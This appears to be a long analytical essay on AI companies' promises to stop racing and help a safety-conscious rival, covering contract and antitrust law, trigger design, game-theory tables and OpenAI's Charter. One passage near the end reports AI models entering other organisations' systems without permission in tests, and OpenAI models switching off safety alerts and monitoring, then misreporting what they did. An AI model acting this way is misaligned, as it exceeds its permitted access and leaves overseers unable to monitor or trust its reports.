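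American courts may also enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and only enforcement can avoid an injustice. A leader that slowed down because it trusted a rival's promise could try this argument. It would be hard to make with OpenAI's sentence, which required nothing of any particular rival and left the specifics to later agreements, so a judge would first have to work out what OpenAI had promised to do. Courts are reluctant to order one company to work for another, so a leader that won its case would probably get money, perhaps after the race was over.

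A detailed contract in which the leader gives something in return would avoid most of these problems. It could include the penalty of 30 to 40, since courts generally accept an agreed penalty that is a reasonable estimate of the loss. But the law may forbid rivals from making such a contract.

### When stopping together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies it to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. A promise only to stop competing might have counted as OpenAI's own decision, and section 1 does not cover a company acting alone. But a rival would presumably have to consent to being assisted, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stopped developing a competing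 product. Felstead concludes that this could break the law, depending on the details.

Some kinds of agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are normally illegal however good the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead shows how much depends on the form of an agreement, using a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which AI developers would pause work when anyone's model failed a test for dangerous abilities.

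| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable, since a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each signs with the same outside auditor, which tells them when to pause | Still a concern, but there is a better argument for the rule of reason |
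| A law requires the pause | None |

A promise to stop competing and help a rival is more credible if the competitors agree on it together, make each commitment depend on the others, and attach payments and penalties. But each of these steps also makes the promise look more like an illegal agreement.

The law is strict because companies often pay a rival to stop competing so that they can charge customers more. Suppose that two firms would each earn 30 if both sold a product, and that one selling alone would earn 100. One firm can pay the other 40 to leave, and both gain. The extra money comes from customers, and the deal doesn't make any invention more likely. In the running example, the gain from stopping and helping comes from a better chance of success, but a judge would see the same kind of payment in both cases.

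The drug company Actavis agreed to keep its cheaper copy of Solvay's testosterone gel, AndroGel, off the market for years and to promote AndroGel to doctors. In return, Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year. The companies described the money as payment for services, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said those services were worth little. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in *FTC v. Actavis*, that such payments can break antitrust law and that courts should judge them by the rule of reason.

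Buyers of computer memory are trying to use the same law against limits on supply. On 14 November 2026, a federal judge allowed their proposed class action against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to go ahead, according to *Judge Lets Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron DRAM Suit Proceed* (Levine, 2026). The judge has not found that the companies did anything wrong.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

An American court now has a case before it about an alleged agreement to slow down for safety. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing models, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent other subscribers and are asking for three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement.

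The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the events they allege. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide limits on the pace of AI progress. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and these responses as acceptance.

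In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs use the request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

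The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving both an agreement and harm. Felstead notes that courts don't treat competitors as conspirators merely because they watch each other and behave alike. Several executives can also endorse an essay without promising one another anything. As for harm, the plaintiffs say they pay the same price for products that are improving more slowly than they should, but they concede that a pact made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale.

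The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google accept that any one company may slow down by itself. They object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to do it together (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). If the court accepted their view, competitors could still make one-sided promises, but not the mutual ones that game theory favours.

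In the latest update, on 3 October, Levine reported that the companies had received the complaint but not yet answered it. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. As of 3 October, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

### Making room for safety agreements

Felstead thinks that most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. But companies may avoid it anyway, because they can't be sure and a lawsuit is expensive. Felstead suggests several ways to reassure them:

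- Congress could extend a law that already protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and those that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. The act excludes limits on output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
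- Congress could exempt the exchange of information and assistance meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. An exemption like this might cover a promiser's help with safety, but it would not obviously cover the promise to stop competing.
- The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. The old ones generally protected joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes, a condition that the last few competitors in a race would struggle to meet.
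- Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. It may decline to answer, and it can change its mind later.

Guidelines and advance answers would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, but an antitrust exemption passed by Congress could. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to give AI companies such an exemption for safety work. Lehane doesn't expect OpenAI to need a waiver, and points out that airlines already share sensitive safety information lawfully.

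Others suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious", because the regulation would keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". The suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real, since companies that wanted higher profits would make the same request and give the same reasons. This objection is stronger against a general exemption than against Felstead's narrow one, under which outsiders could examine the evidence of danger and the pause would have to end.

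A law requiring a trailing competitor to stop would avoid the antitrust problem. The promiser and the leader also could not cancel it by mutual agreement, as they could a contract. They could still lobby the legislature to repeal it, and the law might not bind a rival in another country.

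## What should trigger the promise, and who decides?

A promiser that decides for itself whether its promise has been triggered can keep racing without breaking its word. It only has to conclude that its rival isn't close enough yet, and in the running example that conclusion is worth 30 to it. A contract, a deposit or a law has the same weakness if nobody else can establish when it applies.

### What rivals can see and what a court can check

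Economists call a fact observable if both parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) describes the problem that arises when two parties want a contract to depend on a fact that is observable but not verifiable. Two laboratories may know which of them is ahead, because they hire each other's staff and try to copy each other's results, but a judge knows less than either of them. Choi and Triantis (2010) point out in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that the judge has to learn the facts from two sides with opposite interests, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

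Contracts therefore leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) argues that the owner of the asset concerned has the right to decide whatever is missing. In his example, a power plant built next to a coal mine needs pure coal, but the contract doesn't say how much ash is too much. The mine's owner decides which coal to dig and can charge the plant extra for cleaner coal. Similarly, a promiser that owns its laboratory decides whether the work continues, unless it has agreed on an exact trigger with its rival.

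Some contracts move control to the other party when a measurable event occurs. Hart cites a study of American start-ups in which investors often gained control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set figure. Accountants can't check how close a rival is to an invention the way they can check earnings.

Economists have also designed ways to make people reveal what a court can't check. Hart describes one by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Suppose a mine manager's pay depends on her costs, and she says a load of coal costs 80 to supply when it really costs 60. The power plant can challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and must say whether she will supply the coal for 70. If she accepts, the plant collects her fine, and if she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. She would refuse if her cost were 80, but at 60 she accepts, which shows that she lied.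 By backward induction, she does best to tell the truth at the start.

A version for a race could use a bet. If the promiser says the leader has a 40 per cent chance of finishing within two years and the leader says 60 per cent, the promiser may pay 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the leader finishes in time. It would decline if it believed 40, but would expect to make 10 if it privately believed 60. However, buying the ticket would also prove that the trigger had been met, which would cost the promiser 30. In a race for a prize of 100, the ticket would have to pay more than 300 to be worth buying, assuming its price stayed at half the payout.

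Hart knows of no case of anyone using Maskin and Tirole's mechanism. Experiments with similar mechanisms suggest a reason. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that people often failed to tell the truth even when both sides knew the facts (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*). Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges (*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, 2021). A mechanism they redesigned to allow for this retaliation worked better.

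### Why a contract may be vague on purpose

The trigger could be a number that anyone can check, such as a score on a public test, but companies that buy other companies usually avoid using one. They reserve the right to walk away after a "material adverse change" in the other company's business, without saying how large the change must be. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain that a vague term lets the parties postpone the choice of evidence until there is a dispute.

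Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of a lawsuit can be useful. Suppose a promiser owes the leader 40 if it races on after the trigger, a court is right 80 per cent of the time, and suing costs the leader 10. The leader expects to gain 22 by suing if the trigger has been met, but to lose 2 if it hasn't, so in the second case it doesn't sue. A free test with the same error rate would wrongly require the promiser to stop in one in five cases where the trigger hadn't been met.

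This depends on the cost of suing being proportional to the stakes. If the damages were 400 and suing still cost 10, the leader would sue whatever the facts. Choi and Triantis suggest adjusting the damages or the court procedure, but damages of 40 would not deter a promiser who could gain 300 by continuing to race.

It can make sense to leave a promise vague even about things a court could check. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, showed that when part of a party's performance is unverifiable, it is often best to leave some verifiable parts open too. For example, if a contract fixes how many engineers a promiser must send but can't fix their quality, the promiser has an incentive to send its weakest.

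Vagueness also makes it hard to predict what a court will do. In 2018 a Delaware court released the German company Fresenius from a $4.75 billion contract to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, under a material adverse change clause. *Collaborative Intent* (2022) calls the decision unprecedented. Fresenius and Akorn could at least have a court settle their dispute, but if a public promise is vague and nobody can sue over it, the promiser can interpret it in its own favor.

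OpenAI has tried several kinds of trigger in its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause from 2019, when the only public definition of AGI was the broad one in OpenAI's Charter. According to a press report, a 2023 agreement replaced this definition with a financial test, which required OpenAI's systems to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. The financial test is easier to verify, but a company could pass it with a very popular product that was far from doing most human work.

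In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had reached artificial general intelligence. Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft settled on fixed dates, which nobody can dispute. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever progress the technology made, and Microsoft's licence would last until 2032. Willison concluded that the seven-year-old clause was dead.

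### What "better than even within two years" means

OpenAI's typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", is more precise than most. A leader with a constant hazard rate of *h* a year has a chance of 1 − exp(−2*h*) of finishing within two years, so it reaches the trigger when *h* is about 0.35. A promiser with a rate of 0.2 would then still have about a 36 per cent chance of finishing first (0.2 divided by 0.55). The promise can therefore require it to give up an expected value of more than a third of the prize, before subtracting its costs.

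The promiser can avoid the trigger by disagreeing slightly about the leader's rate. If the promiser puts it at 0.30 instead of 0.35, the estimated chance of success within two years falls to 45 per cent. The average time to success rises only from 2.9 years to 3.3, a difference of about five months, and nobody can forecast an invention that precisely.

The wording also leaves open whether the forecast should allow for the promiser's own work. The leader has an even chance of finishing within two years if nobody else finishes first, but only a 42 per cent chance of winning in that time if the promiser keeps racing at a rate of 0.2. If the forecast does allow for that work, the leader's rate would have to rise to about 0.45 before the promiser had to stop.

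If two competitors have made the promise and both have rates above 0.35, each must stop and help the other. Requiring only the slower one to stop would fix this, but someone would then have to estimate two probabilities instead of one.

The promise needs an end date too. If leaders finish at a constant rate of 0.35 a year, one in eight will still be working after six years, and each of those will still have a 50% chance of finishing within the next two. A promiser may reasonably want to know whether it can start competing again.

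### Early and late triggers

An earlier trigger makes the promiser give up more, and a later one leaves less time for the promiser's help to matter. In the table, the promiser's own rate is fixed at 0.2, and its help is assumed to take six months to have any effect.

| Leader has an even chance of finishing within | Promiser's chance of finishing first if it races on | Chance that the leader finishes before the help takes effect |
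|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 7% |
| 2 years | 37% | 16% |
| 1 year | 22% | 29% |
| 6 months | 13% | 50% |
| 3 months | 7% | 75% |

With the five-year trigger, the promiser would have to stop and help a rival that was slower than itself. With the three-month trigger, the promiser has little to lose, but three times out of four its help arrives after the race is over. Stopping takes effect faster than helping, so a late trigger could still let the leader slow down if it learns in time that its rival has stopped. A promise could also take effect in stages, starting with help on safety when the leader is two years from finishing and requiring a full stop only near the end.

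The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a verifiable trigger and an outside judge, but still paid late. The bank set up the scheme to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries during an outbreak. The Center for Global Development calculated that it could not pay until an outbreak had lasted more than 14 weeks, because it required a 12-week wait and then a test of how fast the disease was spreading. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the estimated cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later, and then to $490 million in a single month.

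The World Bank's pandemic bonds had seven conditions for a payment, according to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*. They paid nothing for Ebola in 2019. On 16 April 2020, an outside agent found that the conditions had been met for COVID-19, which released $195.84 million, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* page. This was 15 weeks after the official start of the outbreak, and GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* reports that the virus was by then well advanced in many of the countries the money was for.

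GlobalCapital blames the complexity of the trigger and points out that earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru have done better. Seismometers measure an earthquake directly. A race to an invention has no such instrument, so its trigger would probably need several indirect measures, and each extra condition could cause delay.

### Bluffing, boasting and silence

Both sides have reason to mislead a judge. A competitor that is level with the promiser has an even chance of winning, and can make victory almost certain by persuading the promiser that the trigger has been met. The promiser gains by denying that the leader is close. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) contrasts verifiable messages with what economists call "cheap talk", messages that require no sacrifice to send and that nobody can check. If a competitor would claim to be close whether or not it was, the promiser learns nothing from the claim.

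Software companies have faced accusations of bluffing like this. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, mentions complaints that Microsoft announced programs it had not yet developed in order to deter competitors. He also cites figures on 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Customers waited at least six months for 60 per cent of them, and at least a year for 22 per cent.

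A leader can show its progress more credibly by publishing results than by just claiming to be ahead, but publishing may help its rival catch up. In Gill's model, the leader discloses results to convince the follower that it is committed to the project, so that the follower quits. When development costs are moderate and the two products would not compete too fiercely, the leader publishes promising results but keeps very good ones secret, unless the follower could learn almost nothing from them. So the leaders with the strongest evidence that they have met a trigger may choose not to publish it.

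Timing also affects whether firms disclose breakthroughs. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early announces this and takes the credit, but a firm that solves it later stays silent, hoping its rival will soon get discouraged and quit. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning also discourage disclosure, which suggests that secrecy will be common in winner-take-all races.

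A promise to stop and help gives the leader a new reason to prove its progress. But the leader has to be confident that the promiser will keep its word, because the proof might make the promiser work harder instead. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win. A firm that learns its rival has made a first breakthrough is discouraged if it hasn't made one itself, but works harder if it has. Kocourek calculates that firms reveal a first breakthrough immediately only if the research is so hard that the rival probably won't catch up soon.

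AI companies have both dismissed news of a rival's progress and acted on it quickly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A promiser could dismiss proof of a rival's lead in much the same way. On another occasion, OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and started working on the problem itself within days.

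Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough but can't prove that it hasn't. If that is right, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the leader, because a promiser could never show that its rival was still far from finishing.

### Judges, audits and forecasts

An outside panel could inspect both competitors' work in confidence and announce only whether the trigger had been met. Ding's model gives some reason to prefer this to public evidence. A laboratory in the model that finds a danger can warn the people who would defend against it, but its rival may infer from a public warning that the laboratory is ahead. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In one of Ding's examples, a public warning makes the rival speed up 61 per cent of the time. If laboratories can also report confidentially,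 the figure falls to 8 per cent, and warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much.

A panel can't keep everything secret, because the promiser learns from its ruling that the leader is close to winning. A promiser that means to cheat would then know when to speed up. So the panel should be able to confirm quickly that the promiser has stopped, and any deposit should be in place before the ruling.

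The competitors would also have to agree on the panel's members, ideally before either was ahead. Each could choose one member and let those two choose a third, as companies often do in arbitration. To remove the promiser's reason to delay the ruling, they could agree that the trigger counts as met if the panel hasn't ruled within a month.

Regular audits, like the outside monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh suggest, could supply the evidence the panel needs. There are two reasons to send the results to the panel and not to the rival. In Kocourek's model, firms do better when they can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough than when they must all reveal everything. In Ding's model, a rival that would speed up only some of the time after a voluntary warning may be certain to do so after seeing the results of a compulsory audit.

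OpenAI's trigger depends on what a laboratory will do in the future, which audits of its past work don't measure. Independent forecasters could estimate this, and their past forecasts would show how much to trust them. A betting market could also estimate it, but a promiser that gains 30 whenever the price stays below 50 per cent can afford to lose a lot of money on bets that keep it there.

The leader could instead back its own forecast with a deposit that it loses if it hasn't finished within two years. Suppose that being believed is worth 40 to it, and that help doesn't change when it finishes. A leader with an even chance of finishing in time will accept any deposit below 80. A bluffer with a hazard rate of 0.1 has only an 18 per cent chance, so a deposit above 49 will deter it. A deposit between 49 and 80 therefore separates the two, although the honest leader loses it half the time.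 The deposit also rewards rushing to meet the deadline, so it would suit a patent race better than one where rushing is dangerous.

### The race to be in front

Competitors that believe the promise will spend more on getting ahead, long before anyone meets the trigger.

A simple lottery contest gives an idea of how much. Two equal competitors spend money to become the leader, and each one's chance of leading is its share of their total spending. If both spend *x*, spending one unit more raises a competitor's chance by about 1/(4*x*). Each keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the gap in value between leading and trailing, equals the one unit it costs. Each therefore spends a quarter of the gap.

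| What happens once one is ahead | Leading is worth | Trailing is worth | Gap | Each spends | Each expects, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep racing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Promiser helps, unpaid | 90 | 0 | 90 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Promiser helps for a third of the prize | 60 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Promiser helps for 39% of the prize | 55 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 40 |

An unpaid promise hurts both competitors, even though both keep it and it makes it more likely that someone succeeds. The more credible the promise is, the more harm it does. If each competitor thought there was only a 50% chance that the other would keep its promise, each would spend 13.75 and expect about 29, compared with 22.5 when the promise is certain to be kept.

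A share of the prize fixes this because it reduces the loss from coming second. In this contest, the promise benefits the two competitors only if the share is more than about 28 per cent. A promiser with no stake in the leader's victory would want at least a third to keep the promise, so a share large enough to make the promise credible also stops it from being wasteful.

The calculation assumes that the competitors are equally able, care only about their average payoff, and believe that everyone will keep to the arrangement. It also assumes that their early spending affects who gets ahead but produces nothing else, though real research usually does. If the spending produced knowledge worth more than about 71 per cent of its cost to other people, the unpaid promise would be better than none once their gain was counted. But if the competitors got ahead by skipping precautions, the extra effort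 would be worse than waste.

Other contest models lead to conclusions similar to the lottery's. In Kocourek's model, where effort does produce progress, a firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain from its next breakthrough.

A sharp trigger probably makes the scramble worse, since a competitor that is only a week ahead on the decisive day gets everything. Requiring a clear lead would help because competitors would no longer gain from a last-minute spurt, although two that were nearly level would both keep racing.

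### Helping only a careful leader

A condition like OpenAI's, which limited its help to safety-minded projects, could change how competitors try to get ahead. Suppose each competitor can be careful or careless early on, and a careless one gets ahead of a careful one two times out of three. The other numbers come from the running example, with unpaid help and without counting early spending or the harm from a disaster.

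| Promise | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 43 | 37 | 40 |
| Help any leader | 45 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Help only a careful leader | 45 | 33 | 50 | 40 |

Without a promise, each competitor does slightly better by being careless, whatever its rival does. A promise to help any leader makes carelessness much more tempting, because the lead is worth more. If only a careful leader can get help, each competitor does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, because a careless competitor gets no help if it leads and has to stop if it falls behind a careful rival.

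The condition still works with a fairly poor judge. If the judge always recognises a careful leader, being careful remains worthwhile as long as the judge mistakes no more than 40 per cent of careless leaders for careful ones.

Paying the promiser weakens the incentive to be careful. If the leader must give the promiser a third of the prize, qualifying for help is worth only 10 to the leader instead of 40. Being careful is then worth less than 2 more than being careless if the rival is careful, and no more if the rival is careless. The competitors would have to choose between a payment that restrains competition for the lead and free help that rewards care more strongly but needs a commitment device to be credible.

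Carefulness is even harder to verify than closeness. A judge could check specific precautions, such as whether the leader had let outsiders test its work or delayed a release after a failed test, but a leader could pass those checks and still be reckless in other ways. The promiser would be the worst judge, because if rivals expected it to call every leader careless, they would have no reason to be careful.

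## What became of AI companies' promises to step aside or slow down?

OpenAI promised to help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", but its Charter names no one to decide which projects qualify. That leaves the decision to OpenAI, which has the most to gain from finding that none do. Since 2018 the promise has also lost some of its legal backing, and OpenAI left it out of its latest statement of principles. Meanwhile, AI companies have started promising to slow down if their rivals do too.

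### What the clause leaves open

Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. On that view, stepping aside for a careful rival could count as success. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was blunter: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the company's restructuring, quoted his remark in *An Open Letter*.

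Other parts of the Charter work against the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating safety alone would not be enough, so it planned to be a serious competitor until it had to stop. It also promised not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and a company that didn't want to help the leader could argue that helping would unduly concentrate power.

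"Value-aligned" could mean that the rival shares OpenAI's values, in which case OpenAI could reject a rival for having a different business model. It could also mean that the rival's AI will reliably do what people want, but nobody could be sure of that until the rival had finished building it.

It is just as unclear what OpenAI would have to do. It might stop competing by closing its most advanced research but go on selling chatbots, which would leave much of its staff and equipment in place. It might help the other company by sending engineers, lending computers or only giving advice on safety.

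OpenAI left these questions to "case-by-case agreements". That was reasonable in 2018, when nobody knew who would be ahead. But an agreement needs two willing parties, and the company that made the promise can prolong negotiations until the race is over if it would rather keep racing.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a commercial company in 2019. That company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Managers who wanted to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival could have cited the agreement if investors objected.

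In October 2025 OpenAI turned the commercial company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for a list of concessions. One of them concerns the Charter. Under the Attorney General of California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation.)

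Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a requirement to adopt the Charter, and concludes that OpenAI has renewed its promise to stop competing and assist a rival. It quotes a lawyer from the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it also points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

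OpenAI's only clear obligation is to publish the Charter. California could go to court if OpenAI took it down. But if OpenAI left it up and kept competing after the condition for stopping was met, California would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI must follow every principle it says it "will use". OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to move the headquarters out of California, but the memorandum requires no such notice for rewriting the Charter. A rival would have little basis for suing under the memorandum because it is not a party to it. OpenAI and the attorney general can also end the memorandum at any time by written agreement.

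Another part of the deal may do more to support OpenAI's promise to step aside, although it doesn't mention the promise. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the promise, so directors who wanted to keep it could argue that stepping aside was a safety decision. That would protect them against shareholders who wanted to keep racing. Directors who didn't want to step aside could still refuse, arguing that OpenAI was the most careful competitor and that the mission required it to win.

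The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the memorandum gives it no explicit power to make the company help a rival. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever research, technology and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. In principle, the board could use these resources to help a rival that is ahead. However, any access to advanced research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, and sharing secrets with a competitor would probably reduce it.

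Much therefore depends on who sits on the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, they had the same members with one exception. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the company, so if votes follow ownership, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine tenths of the other shares. Directors who had the company step aside would therefore be fairly safe from removal as long as the nonprofit backed them.

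### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them. The closest statement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could involve a pause, but the statement is a forecast, not a promise. The pause also wouldn't depend on who is ahead, and OpenAI could resume its work afterwards.

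*Their principles*, a commentary on the change, calls the old promise "the merge clause" and says it is gone. That is true of the new principles, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June and still included the promise. Altman did not mention the Charter, so he neither withdrew the promise nor confirmed it. He wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, but he did not explain why the new ones omit the promise.

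OpenAI probably could not cancel the Charter just by publishing a newer list, since its memorandum with California still refers to the Charter. But a company leading the race needs more than a promise that hasn't been formally withdrawn when it decides whether it can risk slowing down.

### Does the promise already apply?

Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the promise in 2026 would probably point to Anthropic, its main rival. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. On this argument, Anthropic is safety-conscious if any competitor is. The companies' leaders also talk as if AI far more capable than people may be close. If Anthropic is ahead and has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI should already have stopped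 competing and offered its help.

OpenAI could reply that nobody has established that Anthropic is closer to AGI. Amodei wrote in November that America's leading AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that far behind would have nearly as good a chance as the leader of building AGI within two years. The Charter's promise applies to a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", so OpenAI can say that it is just as close.

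OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is careful enough. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI's record is no better. Its models have also reached beyond their test environments. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, and had then given answers that did not match what they had done. But the Charter's test is whether the rival is safety-conscious, not whether it is safer than OpenAI, so OpenAI could reject a rival more careful than itself.

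These replies are good enough that nobody can show OpenAI has broken its promise. The much more serious problem is that they would be nearly as good if a rival really were about to win.

### "We will if you will"

Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's 12 September essay on limiting the pace of AI and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In an interview described by Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Altman said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

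A promise to slow down together is easier to keep than a promise to step aside. If every competitor slows by the same amount, each keeps roughly the same chance of winning, whereas a company that steps aside gives up its chance entirely. But a promise to slow down if others do is also easy to make, because the company doesn't have to slow down until another one does. Two companies can both sincerely support a slowdown and still race at full speed because each is waiting for the other.

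Outside observers doubted that these particular companies could cooperate. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for the race towards ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have come more slowly without their rivalry. The companies' public agreement also drew an antitrust lawsuit within a week.

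AI companies have taken some steps towards a shared arrangement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a joint standards body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, although Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Anthropic has also given itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI research. It will be easy to check whether Anthropic meets that deadline, but meeting it would not show that the company will follow the policy.

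Amodei has also asked the government to slow everyone down. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he proposed federal legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under such a law, a company could slow down without wondering whether its American rivals would do the same.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train the most advanced models should have four layers of checks:

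- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
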